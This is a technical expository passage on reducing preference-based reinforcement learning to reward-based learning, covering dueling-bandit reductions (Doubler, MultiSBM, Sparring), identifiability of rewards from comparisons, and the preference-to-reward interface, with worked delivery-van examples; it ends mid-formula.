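# Reducing preference-based reinforcement learning to reward-based reinforcement learning

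## Learning from comparisons and learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, say, or a language model) learns by trial and error. The agent takes a series of actions, receives a number called a reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. This works well when somebody can write the reward down, as with the score of a game, but for many tasks nobody can. It is hard to write a formula for what makes a summary good or a robot's movement natural, yet most people can look at two attempts and say which they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models.

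Many algorithms for reward-based reinforcement learning already have proven guarantees. If we could efficiently convert comparisons into rewards, we could use these algorithms for preferences too, without a separate theory. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argue that this is roughly true for a wide range of preference models. Whether they are right depends on some assumptions about the people making the comparisons, and on which resources one counts when measuring efficiency.

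### The decision process

The theory mostly concerns an episodic Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps H in each episode, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state.

Here is a small example with H = 2. A driver leaves a depot with one parcel. At the first step, the driver takes either the back road, which always gets the parcel there on time, or the motorway. Half the time the motorway is clear and the parcel arrives early. The other half there is a jam, and at the second step the driver either waits and delivers late or goes home without delivering the parcel. The rewards of the four end states are 1 for early, 0.5 for on time, 0.2 for late and 0 for undelivered.

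A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one episode, for instance depot, motorway, jam, wait. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. Taking the motorway and waiting out any jam has value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Taking the back road has value 0.5, as does taking the motorway and giving up in jams. The first policy is therefore optimal. A policy is ε-optimal, or near-optimal, if its value is at most ε below the best, so taking the back road is 0.1-optimal but not 0.05-optimal.

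Regret is the total shortfall over all episodes. A learner who takes the back road in 200 of 1,000 episodes and follows the best policy in the rest has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

A reinforcement learning problem with only one step and no states to move between is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks an action, or "arm", and sees a reward. Much of the theory of learning from comparisons began with the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins.

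### The comparison oracle

Now hide the rewards. The learner still sees states and actions, but the only way to find out how good a trajectory is, is to put it next to another one and ask. The source of the answers, a person or a model of one, is the comparison oracle, and the binary answers are preference feedback. The standard model of the oracle is

P(first preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)),

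where r is a hidden reward and σ, the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Wang and colleagues let the oracle judge either whole trajectories or single state-action pairs. They also require that the learner has really produced whatever it submits, because people may be unable to judge artificial examples. Preferences that follow the formula are utility-based preferences.

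The most common link is the logistic one, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. In the van example, an early delivery beats an on-time one (a difference of 0.5) with probability 0.62, and beats an undelivered parcel (a difference of 1) with probability 0.73. A difference of 5 would give 0.993. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) mainly uses the linear link, (1 + x)/2, for rewards between 0 and 1. Under that link, the probabilities for the same two comparisons are 0.75 and 1. The choice of link matters a good deal, because a dispatcher with these rewards would prefer the undelivered parcel to the early one about 27 times in 100 under the logistic link and never under the linear link.

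### What comparisons say about rewards

Anyone who knows r and σ can simulate a comparison by applying σ to the difference in rewards and using the result as the probability that the first option is preferred. Recovering rewards from comparisons is harder because each answer provides only one bit, but repeating the question helps to estimate the difference. If the dispatcher prefers early to on-time delivery in 62% of many answers, and the link is logistic, then inverting σ gives a difference of ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49, which is close to the true 0.5.

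Comparisons cannot recover the level of the rewards, however often they are repeated. Adding 3 to all four rewards in the example leaves every difference unchanged, so every answer keeps its probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) make it about trajectories in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, and for that reason state their guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities instead of rewards. The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount and cancels out of the regret. The usual remedy is to fix one trajectory as the comparator and measure all the others against it.

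How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on what the oracle will compare. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the oracle judges fragments of any length, including an empty fragment that earns nothing, logistic comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, including the additive constant. If it judges only whole trajectories, the comparisons leave the constant undetermined, along with some of how the reward is spread over the steps. In both cases, all the reward functions that fit the comparisons have the same optimal policies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats a model in which the amount of noise is also unknown. The comparisons then don't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling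 the rewards and the noise together changes no probability.

Noise in the answers is an advantage here. An oracle that always picked the better trajectory would reveal only an order: early, on time, late, undelivered. That order fits a reward of 0.5 for on-time delivery, which makes the motorway the better choice (0.6 against 0.5), but it also fits a reward of 0.7, which makes the back road better (0.7 against 0.6). Logistic answers make it possible to distinguish between these rewards, because the frequency of "mistakes" shows how large each difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form.

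A reward r that fits the preferences may also not exist. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each more than half the time, and no assignment of rewards can produce that pattern under the formula above. The term "general preferences" covers any table of pairwise win probabilities, whether or not a reward can produce it.

### Three costs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward arrives with the episode, so episodes and rewards don't need separate counts. Learning from comparisons requires two measures. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the learner runs before it has a near-optimal policy, and query complexity is the number of comparisons it asks for. A simulator may supply millions of episodes for very little money, while each comparison takes a person's time. For a robot that wears out, limiting episodes could matter more than limiting comparisons.

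Comparisons are weak evidence, so the second number can become large. Measuring a single reward difference of about 0.5 through the logistic link, with a standard error of 0.1, takes roughly 400 answers. A flatter link requires more answers, so most guarantees involve its smallest slope, the slope constant α. The simplest conversion would require asking people about every trajectory the algorithm generates. Wang and colleagues object that the human workload would then grow in proportion to the number of episodes, and that training would have to pause for their answers at each iteration.

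When a learner plays two arms at once, regret can be defined in more than one way. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) describes two standard definitions for dueling bandits. Average regret is the mean shortfall of the pair, and weak regret is the shortfall of the better member alone. If the van's learner compares the patient motorway policy with the back road, the average regret is 0.05 and the weak regret is zero. In this reference, dueling regret means the kind that counts both members. Playing the best arm against itself adds no regret, but, as Ailon and colleagues point out, the answer is then a fair coin toss and carries no information. Reward-based bandits do not have this tension in the same form.

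### What a reduction promises

In computer science, a reduction solves one problem by means of another. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) describes a reduction as a pair of maps. The first translates instances of problem A, which we want to solve, into instances of problem B, which we can solve. The second translates solutions of B back into solutions of A. For learning problems, the second map must also turn nearly optimal solutions of B into nearly optimal solutions of A.

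Here A is learning from comparisons and B is learning from rewards. The outward map turns comparisons into numbers while the learner is running. The return map is trivial, since a policy for one problem is already a policy for the other. A black-box reduction is a wrapper that performs this conversion around an unmodified reward-based algorithm, without relying on how the algorithm works. This is attractive because existing algorithms and their theorems carry over, as would any better algorithm developed in the future.

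The theorems carry over only if the wrapper's rewards satisfy their assumptions. Estimated rewards are always slightly wrong, so Wang and colleagues require a robust algorithm for their wrapper, the preference-to-reward interface (P2R). A robust algorithm still finds a near-optimal policy when every reward it receives has a small bounded error.

A careless wrapper can fail completely. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* gives an example.

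This 2024 paper considers a wrapper that treats a pair of policies as one action and the outcome of their duel as its reward. An effective reward-based algorithm will then favor the most lopsided duel, which is the best policy against the worst. In the van example, it would settle on the patient motorway policy against the back road and incur 0.05 in average regret every round, or 50 after 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, under this wrapper, any algorithm whose regret on the reward problem grows slowly has dueling regret proportional to the number of rounds, unless all policies are equally good.

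### How often a reward function can surprise

A wrapper can save comparisons if it can predict the reward of a new trajectory from the answers it already has. The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, measures how far this is possible. They picture a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters, but each statement she makes must not follow from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before her position is known.

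More exactly, the eluder dimension depends on a class of possible reward functions and a tolerance ε. A trajectory is independent of earlier ones at tolerance ε′ if two functions in the class differ by more than ε′ on it, while the square root of their summed squared differences on the earlier ones is at most ε′. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is independent of those before it, at a single tolerance ε′ ≥ ε.

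Suppose the reward of a delivery is an unknown weight times the minutes saved plus another unknown weight times the fuel used. The rewards of two deliveries with different ratios of minutes to fuel determine both weights, and therefore the reward of every other delivery. For d features and an error tolerance ε, Russo and Van Roy get a dimension of order d log(1/ε). In their contrasting example, exactly one of n actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Observing a reward of 0 rules out only that action, so the dimension is n.

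According to the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension is exponentially large even for a single ReLU neuron, a linear function with its negative values cut off at zero. The notes add that this can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better on that class. Still, a bound on comparisons in terms of eluder dimension is informative for linear rewards but may be of little use for neural networks, where practitioners would most like to apply it.

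The unknown constant also reappears here, because Wang and colleagues have to enlarge the class of reward functions to include all their shifted copies. For linear rewards, this adds one feature. For a general class, their bound on the enlarged class's dimension is of order H/ε times the original dimension to the power 1.5. The constant can therefore weaken the guarantee on the number of comparisons, even though it doesn't affect the choice of policy.

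### The practical version, and the dispute

Developers of language models have been converting comparisons into rewards for years. The basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is to train a model that can follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, fit a reward model to them, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that when the reward is linear, the fitting step is a logistic regression on differences between features. The reinforcement learning step usually penalizes the policy for moving too far from the starting model, since the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the fitted reward. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes methods that use automatically checkable rewards.

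This recipe converts comparisons into rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues caution that, without a good initial dataset, collecting trajectories that cover everything the reward model must score is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their wrapper instead collects comparisons while the reinforcement learning algorithm runs.

There are three main views on reducing preferences to rewards. The first is that a black-box conversion makes learning from preferences essentially no harder than learning from rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' recent result for bandits, that the two kinds of feedback are equally efficient statistically, supports this view. The second is that a wrapper wastes too many comparisons, so they should be built into the learning algorithm itself, a white-box method. The third and most sceptical view is that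 there may be no reward to recover, in which case the learner needs a different goal, such as the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. The views disagree on whether the link function must be known, whether people's comparisons fit a reward at all, how much a flat link function hurts learning, and what is lost when people judge only whole trajectories.

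## The view that preferences are no harder: the first reductions, for bandits

Researchers first worked out how to use a reward-based algorithm to learn from comparisons for bandits, the one-step case of reinforcement learning. In 2014, Ailon and colleagues gave three reductions, called Doubler, MultiSBM and Sparring. They proved regret bounds for Doubler and MultiSBM. Sparring did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a bound for it.

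### Two arms and a hidden utility

A dueling bandit has K arms. In each of T rounds the learner picks a left arm and a right arm, and the comparison oracle says which it prefers. Ailon and colleagues give every arm x a hidden average utility μ(x) between 0 and 1. Playing the arm produces a random utility with that average, which the learner never sees. If the left arm produces u and the right arm v, the linear link gives

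P(right preferred) = (1 + v − u)/2.

Their motivating example is a search engine with several ranking functions. It interleaves the results of two of them on one page, and the user's clicks indicate which ranking did better.

The delivery van also works as an example if each arm is a complete plan for the day. Taking the motorway and waiting out any jam has average utility 0.6, the back road has 0.5, and never leaving the depot has 0. With the motorway plan on the right and the back road on the left, the difference in utility on a clear day is 0.5, and the motorway wins with probability 0.75. In a jam the difference is −0.3 and the probability is 0.35. The average probability is 0.55, which is also what the link gives for the difference between the two average utilities. This match, which other links do not guarantee, lets the proofs ignore the randomness of the utilities and work with μ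 alone.

Regret here is dueling regret, the average shortfall of the two arms. Ailon and colleagues also considered a version that counts only the chosen item, since a user who picks one item experiences only that item. They showed that the expected regret of this version is never larger than dueling regret, provided that the better item is more likely to win, so a bound on dueling regret covers both. For the motorway and the back road, dueling regret is 0.05 per round, and counting only the chosen plan gives −0.035. The second figure is negative because the winner is usually the motorway on clear days and the back road on days with a jam, which is better than taking the motorway every day.

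### Doubler: hold one side still

All three reductions use an ordinary bandit algorithm as a black box. The wrapper can reset it, ask it for an arm, and give it a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm. The obvious reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but we learn little from a win unless we know how strong the opponent was. Doubler therefore keeps the distribution of opponents fixed for long stretches.

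It divides the rounds into epochs of length 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each epoch goes as follows.

1. Doubler resets the black box.
2. In every round it draws the left arm at random from the list of right arms that it played in the previous epoch. (In the first epoch the left arm is an arbitrary fixed one.)
3. The black box proposes the right arm.
4. The oracle compares the two, and Doubler gives the black box a reward of 1 if the right arm won and 0 if it lost.
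5. When the epoch ends, its right arms become the new list.

Let μ′ be the average utility of the arms on the current list. Since Doubler draws from the same list throughout the epoch, playing y on the right earns the black box an expected reward of

(1 + μ(y) − μ′)/2.

This is an ordinary bandit problem. Each arm's expected reward is half its utility plus a shift that is the same for every arm, so the best arm is still the best and the gaps between arms are halved. Suppose that in the second epoch the van's right arms were the depot, the back road, and the motorway twice. Then μ′ is 0.425, and in the third epoch the expected rewards are 0.5875 for the motorway, 0.5375 for the back road and 0.2875 for the depot. If the list had a higher average utility, all three rewards would be lower by the same amount. The shift differs between epochs, so Doubler has to reset the black box each time.

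To bound the regret, let B(n) be the largest expected regret that the black box can have after n rounds. In an epoch of 2^i rounds, the black box's regret is half the total shortfall of the right arms. This equals the right side's share of the dueling regret, so that share is at most B(2^i). The left side repeats the black box's choices from the previous epoch, so its average share per round is at most B(2^(i−1))/2^(i−1). The current epoch is twice as long as the previous one, so the left side's total share is at most 2B(2^(i−1)). Each epoch's bound therefore counts once for the right side and twice for the left side in the next epoch, which gives a bound on the total regret of about three times the sum of B(2), B(4), B(8) and so on.

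How much this increases the regret depends on how B grows. If B grows like a power of T, such as √T, the last few epochs contribute most of the sum, and Doubler loses only a constant factor. If B grows like (log T)^p, the epochs contribute more evenly, and since there are about log T of them, the regret becomes of order (log T)^(p+1). In a run of 32,000 rounds, Doubler reaches its 14th epoch, so the black box has started from scratch 14 times.

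For a finite set of arms, a standard black box is UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), which plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. If Δ is an arm's shortfall from the best arm, and G is the sum of 1/Δ over all arms except the best, then UCB has regret of order G log T when it receives rewards, and Doubler with UCB as its black box has regret of order G log² T.

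Doubler also works for infinitely many arms, which the earlier tournament-style algorithms for dueling bandits could not handle. If the arms are the points of a compact convex set in d dimensions and utility is linear, existing algorithms give Doubler a regret of roughly √T, with no extra logarithmic factor. One drawback is that the memory needed for the list can grow in proportion to T. In the linear case, Doubler can store only the average of the list and play that point, because it has the same expected utility as a random draw from the list.

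### MultiSBM: one learner for each opponent

MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm for finite sets of arms. It runs K copies of the black box, which the paper calls a "singleton bandit machine" (SBM), with one copy for each possible left arm. In each round, the left arm is the previous round's right arm. That arm's copy proposes the new right arm, and only that copy receives the result.

Each copy therefore always has the same opponent. For the back road's copy, the expected reward of every arm y is (1 + μ(y) − 0.5)/2 whatever the other copies do, and the copy never has to be reset.

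The proof shows that in the long run the K copies together have the regret of a single copy, rather than K times as much, because of a feedback loop. When a copy proposes good arms, the best arm is more often on the left in the next round, so the best arm's copy runs more often and proposes better arms still. The copy for a poor arm runs only when some other copy has just proposed that arm, which happens about log T times. Its own regret is logarithmic in that number, so it is of order log log T.

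The argument needs more from the black box than a bound on expected regret, because the number of rounds that each copy gets is itself random. The chance of playing a bad arm more than s times must fall at least as fast as s^(−q), for an exponent q of at least 3. UCB satisfies this if one makes its uncertainty bonus slightly larger. The regret of MultiSBM is then of order

q G (ln T + K ln K + K ln ln T + the sum of ln(1/Δ)).

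For very large T the first term dominates, and the regret is comparable to that of UCB with real rewards. Ignoring hidden constants, ln T overtakes K ln K only once T exceeds K^K, which is about 47,000 rounds for six arms and ten billion for ten. The bound may well be pessimistic, but it does not establish that comparisons are as good as rewards over a short run.

### Sparring: two learners against each other

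Sparring is the simplest of the three. One copy of the black box chooses the left arm and another chooses the right arm. The copy whose arm wins receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0.

The analysis is hard because both copies now change their choices over time. Suppose the left copy tries the back road early, while the right copy is still trying the depot plan, and tries the motorway only later, when the right copy has settled on it too. The back road will have won 75% of its duels and the motorway 50%, although the motorway is better. An algorithm that compares these averages would wrongly favour the back road. Ailon and colleagues could not rule out that both copies get stuck on poor arms in this way.

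They had a reason for optimism. Some bandit algorithms are built for adversarial problems, in which rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. If Sparring runs two such algorithms, its regret is at most a constant times theirs. But the usual guarantee for adversarial problems is of order √(KT), and the authors hoped for the logarithmic regret that is possible when utilities stay fixed. They conjectured that Sparring's regret is also close to the combined regret of its two copies when utilities are fixed.

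### The reverse reduction

These results show that comparisons are not much worse than rewards. Showing that they are no better requires a reduction in the other direction, which uses a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary bandit problem. Ailon and colleagues call this reduction an easy exercise. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) write it out for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*.

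Whenever the dueling algorithm selects two arms to duel, the reduction pulls both, declares the one with the higher reward the winner, and breaks ties with a coin toss. With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the first arm wins outright with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the two tie with probability 0.5. The first arm's total chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, exactly as under the linear link, so the simulated duels are indistinguishable from real ones. Each duel takes two pulls, and the regret of the pulls is exactly twice the dueling regret.

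Any lower bound on bandit regret is therefore also a lower bound on dueling regret under the linear link, up to a constant. If a dueling algorithm could beat it, the simulation would beat the bandit bound, which is impossible. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) follows the reduction from bandits to dueling bandits with a second one, from dueling bandits to problems in which the learner plays more than two arms at once. For adversarial preferences, the bound of order √(KT) holds through both reductions.

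Sharma and colleagues use the reduction to show that their algorithm is nearly optimal. They study continuous sets of actions in which similar actions have similar utilities. Reward-based algorithms for this setting repeatedly divide the space into regions and discard those that look poor. With comparisons, the scores of two regions can't be compared if they come from different opponents, so they compare every region with one reference arm, which they update between stages. The regret has the same exponent of T as the best possible regret with rewards. Like Doubler, the algorithm relies on a fixed comparator, but it isn't a black-box reduction because they rebuilt the reward-based algorithm around comparisons.

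### The experiments

Ailon and colleagues tested their reductions on problems with six arms, a number they considered realistic for comparing search engines. They made 15 problems by combining five sets of utilities with three links. In the easiest set, one arm had utility 0.8 and the rest had 0.2. In the others, one or more arms came within 0.1 of the best. The links were the linear link, the logistic link, and a ratio link under which x beats y with probability μ(x)/(μ(x) + μ(y)). The 16th problem used a table of win probabilities that earlier researchers had estimated from a working search engine.

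They ran their three reductions and two existing algorithms, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, for up to 32,000 rounds, and averaged the regret over 400 runs. Sparring had the lowest regret on all 16 problems. MultiSBM and Interleaved Filter came next, and MultiSBM was the better of the two in many settings. Doubler, which has the most general proof, did worse than both.

Only five of the 16 problems use the linear link, so the main theorems don't cover most of this success. (An appendix extends the MultiSBM bound to some other links, including the ratio link if no utility is too close to zero.) In the search engine table, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B also beats C 55% of the time. No strictly increasing link can produce these numbers from a hidden reward. Since A has the same margin over B and C, their rewards would have to be equal, and then B could not beat C more than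 half the time. The discrepancy may only be estimation error, but Sparring did well on this table even though, taken at face value, it is inconsistent with any hidden reward under such a link.

Six arms are few, however, and good average performance on 16 problems does not exclude a bad case.

### What later work proved about Sparring

The first proofs covered variants of Sparring in adversarial settings. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, describes one variant, REX3, for a setting where an adversary sets every arm's utility to 0 or 1 in each round. REX3 queries a single learner twice instead of using two learners, and its regret is of order √(KT log K). *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017) uses the same approach, called SelfSparring, to choose any number of arms at once.

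For fixed utilities, the breakthrough was a better bandit algorithm, *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018). Zimmert and Seldin observed that when a Sparring learner's opponent changes, the rewards of all arms rise and fall together, but the differences between them stay fixed. In the van example, the motorway's chance of winning is always 0.05 higher than the back road's, whatever the other side plays. Tsallis-INF was the first algorithm with logarithmic regret in environments of this kind, and two copies of it give Sparring a regret of order G log T if there is a unique best arm. If an adversary changes the utilities, the same algorithm still has regret of order √(KT).

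Tsallis-INF avoids comparing wins against different opponents by estimating each arm's total loss over all rounds. When it plays an arm with probability w and suffers a loss, it adds 1/w to that arm's estimate and leaves the others unchanged. On average, each estimate equals the loss the arm would have suffered if the algorithm had played it in every round. All the estimates therefore cover the same sequence of opponents, and fluctuations shared by all arms cancel when the algorithm compares them. After t rounds, the algorithm plays an arm with gap Δ with a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² plays, each of which adds Δ to the regret, so the regret grows logarithmically with T.

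Zimmert and Seldin also report that UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard method, can have almost linear regret when an adversary moves the baseline, and conclude that both are unsuitable for Sparring. This doesn't quite refute the 2014 conjecture, because each learner in Sparring faces another learner, not an adversary, and that learner may never produce the harmful sequences. But it means that UCB's usual guarantee is not enough to prove the conjecture. Sparring can treat its learners as black boxes only if their regret stays low when the baseline moves, which is not true of many good bandit algorithms.

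### Preferences without utilities

So far every proof has relied on hidden utilities or something close to them. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, showed that the Sparring reduction does not need them. They allow any table of win probabilities, which may even change from round to round. Write P(k, x) for the probability that k beats x. If the learner plays x and y, its regret against a fixed arm k in that round is

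½ (P(k, x) + P(k, y) − 1),

which is zero if k would win half the time against the learner's choices. There are again two bandit learners, each of which suffers a loss of 1 when its arm loses.

One of the two arms loses in every round, so the two learners' losses always add up to 1. If k replaced x against y, and separately replaced y against x, its expected losses in these two duels would add up to 2 − P(k, x) − P(k, y). Subtracting this from 1 gives P(k, x) + P(k, y) − 1, which is twice the regret in the formula. The expected dueling regret against k is therefore exactly half the sum of the two learners' regrets against k. This identity involves no reward or link.

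With Tsallis-INF as the learner, the regret against any fixed arm is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for every sequence of tables. For six arms and 32,000 rounds, that is about 1,750 out of a possible 16,000. The logarithmic bound requires a fixed table with a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats each of the others more than half the time. The regret is then of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the other arms, where Δ is now the winner's probability of beating that arm minus one half. The bounds for earlier algorithms in this setting had extra terms that grew with K² or with the inverse square of the smallest margin. Here a plain reduction to bandits gave a better guarantee than a decade of algorithms designed for duels, which is probably the best evidence for the first view in the bandit setting.

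Saha and Gaillard also allow an adversary to alter some of the answers, which increases the regret by at most twice the total alteration. In experiments with ten arms, their method generally had lower regret than four existing algorithms, including when they flipped 20% or 40% of the answers at random. Random flipping is a weaker test than it may appear, because at these rates it multiplies every margin by 0.6 or 0.2 but leaves the winner in place, which slows learning without misleading the learner.

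The same reduction extends other bandit results to preference feedback. *One Arrow, Two Kills* (2022) applies it to problems where some arms are unavailable in some rounds, and obtains worst-case regret of order √T, improving on the T^(2/3) of earlier algorithms.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no Condorcet winner, but the √(KT) bound still holds against each of the three arms. Over a long run, no single arm would have won much more than half its duels against the learner's choices, so the overall mixture of those choices is close to a von Neumann winner. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes Sparse Sparring, a version that gradually excludes poor arms. If the von Neumann winner is unique and uses only s of the K arms, Sparse Sparring's regret is of order √(sT), up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T. Two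 learners can also play each other in multi-step problems, which matters most when there is no reward to recover.

### From arms to policies

In principle, each policy for a multi-step problem can be treated as an arm. But ten states, two actions and five steps already allow 2^50 deterministic policies, about a million billion, which makes a bound that grows with √K too large to be useful. Doubler accepts structured sets of arms, but to use it here, its black box would have to be a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from one win or loss per trajectory. Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward at every step.

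A tempting shortcut is the careless wrapper described earlier, which rewards a pair of policies for the outcome of their duel. The proof in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* shows why it fails. Write V for the value of a policy. The largest possible margin in a duel is V(best) − V(worst). If the algorithm plays the pair (π₁, π₂), it falls short of this margin by

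[V(best) − V(π₁)] + [V(π₂) − V(worst)].

If the algorithm is good, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Neither bracket can be negative, so each of the two parts must also grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The first policy then approaches the best one, as it should, but the second approaches the worst.

The shortcut fails because of its choice of reward. A single algorithm controls both sides of the comparison and gets more reward when one of them loses badly. In Doubler, MultiSBM and Sparring, an arm yields reward only when it wins, so no learner gains by proposing a bad arm. The theorem therefore rules out this particular wrapper but not other black-box reductions.

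The paper's own solution is a white-box method. It starts from an optimistic algorithm, one that keeps a set of all the models of the environment and the reward that are still plausible given the data, and acts on the most favourable of them. The new method keeps the set of models but changes how the algorithm uses it. In each round, it

1. works out which models are consistent with the trajectories and answers so far;
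2. lists the candidate policies, meaning those that are optimal in at least one of these models;
3. finds the two candidates whose margin is most uncertain, in the sense that two plausible models disagree about it the most, and runs both;
4. adds the two trajectories and the oracle's answer to the data.

Suppose the data so far put the motorway plan's value between 0.55 and 0.7, the back road's between 0.45 and 0.6, and the depot plan's below 0.1. The shortcut would keep choosing the depot plan because it loses. The method instead drops that plan, since it can't be the best, and compares the motorway with the back road.

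To see why the regret stays low, assume that the true model is among the plausible ones, which holds with high probability. The best policy is then a candidate. Any other candidate π is optimal in some plausible model, where its shortfall from the best policy is zero or less. So the true shortfall of π is no larger than the disagreement between that model and the true one about the margin between the two policies. The method plays the duel with the largest disagreement of all, which limits the regret of both its policies. Playing this duel also produces data that reduce the disagreement, so the method learns a good deal in any round where the regret is not small.

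How long this can go on depends on the eluder dimension. The method needs it for differences between two rewards, and the paper shows that this is at most nine times the dimension for single rewards at half the tolerance. With one comparison at the end of each episode, S states, A actions and H steps, the dueling regret over T rounds is of order

(S√(HA) + √(d_E d_C)) √T,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class and d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely. The same paper's bound for an algorithm that receives direct ratings of single trajectories has the same form, so in terms of regret, comparisons again cost only a constant or logarithmic factor.

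This result lacks the main attraction of a black-box reduction because it needs access to the algorithm's set of plausible models, which many practical reinforcement learning algorithms don't maintain. The third step also searches over all pairs of candidate policies and all pairs of plausible models, and the theorem doesn't bound the search's computing time. Like all the bandit reductions above, the method requires a comparison in every round, so the number of human answers grows as fast as the number of rounds.

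## The preference-to-reward interface

The preference-to-reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues provides the strongest argument that learning from preferences is no harder than learning from rewards. Like Doubler, P2R is a black-box reduction with a fixed comparator, but it works for problems with many steps and does not need a comparison in every round. It sits between a reinforcement learning algorithm and the comparison oracle. The algorithm sends P2R a trajectory and gets back a number, which it treats as the reward. P2R queries the oracle only when it cannot predict this number from the oracle's earlier answers.

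### How the wrapper produces a reward

Before training starts, P2R must be given a class of possible reward functions. It keeps a set of plausible functions, which at first is the whole class. It also runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as the comparator. When the RL algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R does the following.

1. If τ already has a label, P2R returns that label.
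2. Otherwise it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every plausible reward function r. If the largest and smallest results differ by less than 2ε₀, it returns any one of them and stores it. This costs no comparisons.
3. If they differ by more, the oracle compares τ with τ₀ m times. Let w be the share of these comparisons that τ wins.
4. The label is the number x for which σ(x) is closest to w.
5. P2R adds τ and its label to the data. It then drops every reward function whose squared discrepancies from the labels in the data add up to more than a threshold β, and returns the label.

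Take the delivery van again, and suppose that the random policy ran into the jam and went home, so that τ₀ is the undelivered parcel. Suppose we also know that the dispatcher's reward is some fixed amount for delivering the parcel, plus another amount for each hour ahead of schedule. (If both amounts are 0.5, the early parcel arrives an hour ahead and the late one 36 minutes behind, this gives the same rewards as before.)

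The algorithm first submits an early delivery. The plausible functions give it different values, so P2R collects, say, 400 comparisons with τ₀. The early delivery wins 292 of them, or 73%. Under the logistic link, the label is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99, which is close to the true difference of 1.

This label determines the sum of the two amounts but not how the sum splits between them, so an on-time delivery needs comparisons too. If it wins 250 out of 400 comparisons, its label is 0.51. The fixed amount is then about 0.51 and the hourly amount about 0.48. P2R can then label a late delivery without any comparisons, as 0.51 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.22. The true value is 0.2. A delivery 20 minutes early would also need no comparisons.

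All labels are relative to τ₀, which shifts the reward of every trajectory by the same constant and so does not affect the choice of policy. If the oracle compares single state-action pairs, the shift occurs at every step, which is harmless only because every episode in the model has exactly H steps. If episodes could end early, adding a constant to each step's reward would make long episodes look better or worse than they are.

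### What the theorem assumes and promises

The guarantee has three conditions. First, the true reward function must belong to the class. Second, the link function σ must be known, with σ(0) = 1/2 and a slope of at least α over the whole range of possible reward differences. Wang and colleagues give examples in which the best policy is impossible to identify because the link is unknown or has no minimum slope. Third, the reinforcement learning algorithm must be robust, as measured by g(ε), the largest error in each trajectory's reward at which the algorithm still finds an ε-optimal policy.

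In later work, Shi and colleagues also assume a known link, and they compare each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites the P2R result as a reduction that holds "under suitable conditions".

Let d be the eluder dimension of the reward class at tolerance ε₀, after adding the shifted copies that the unknown constant makes necessary. P2R sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2 and β = ε₀²/4, and m is of order d ln(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The theorem then says the following. If the algorithm needs C episodes to find an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ, despite reward errors of up to g(ε), then with P2R it needs the same C episodes and, up to logarithmic factors, about

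d² / (α² g(ε)²)

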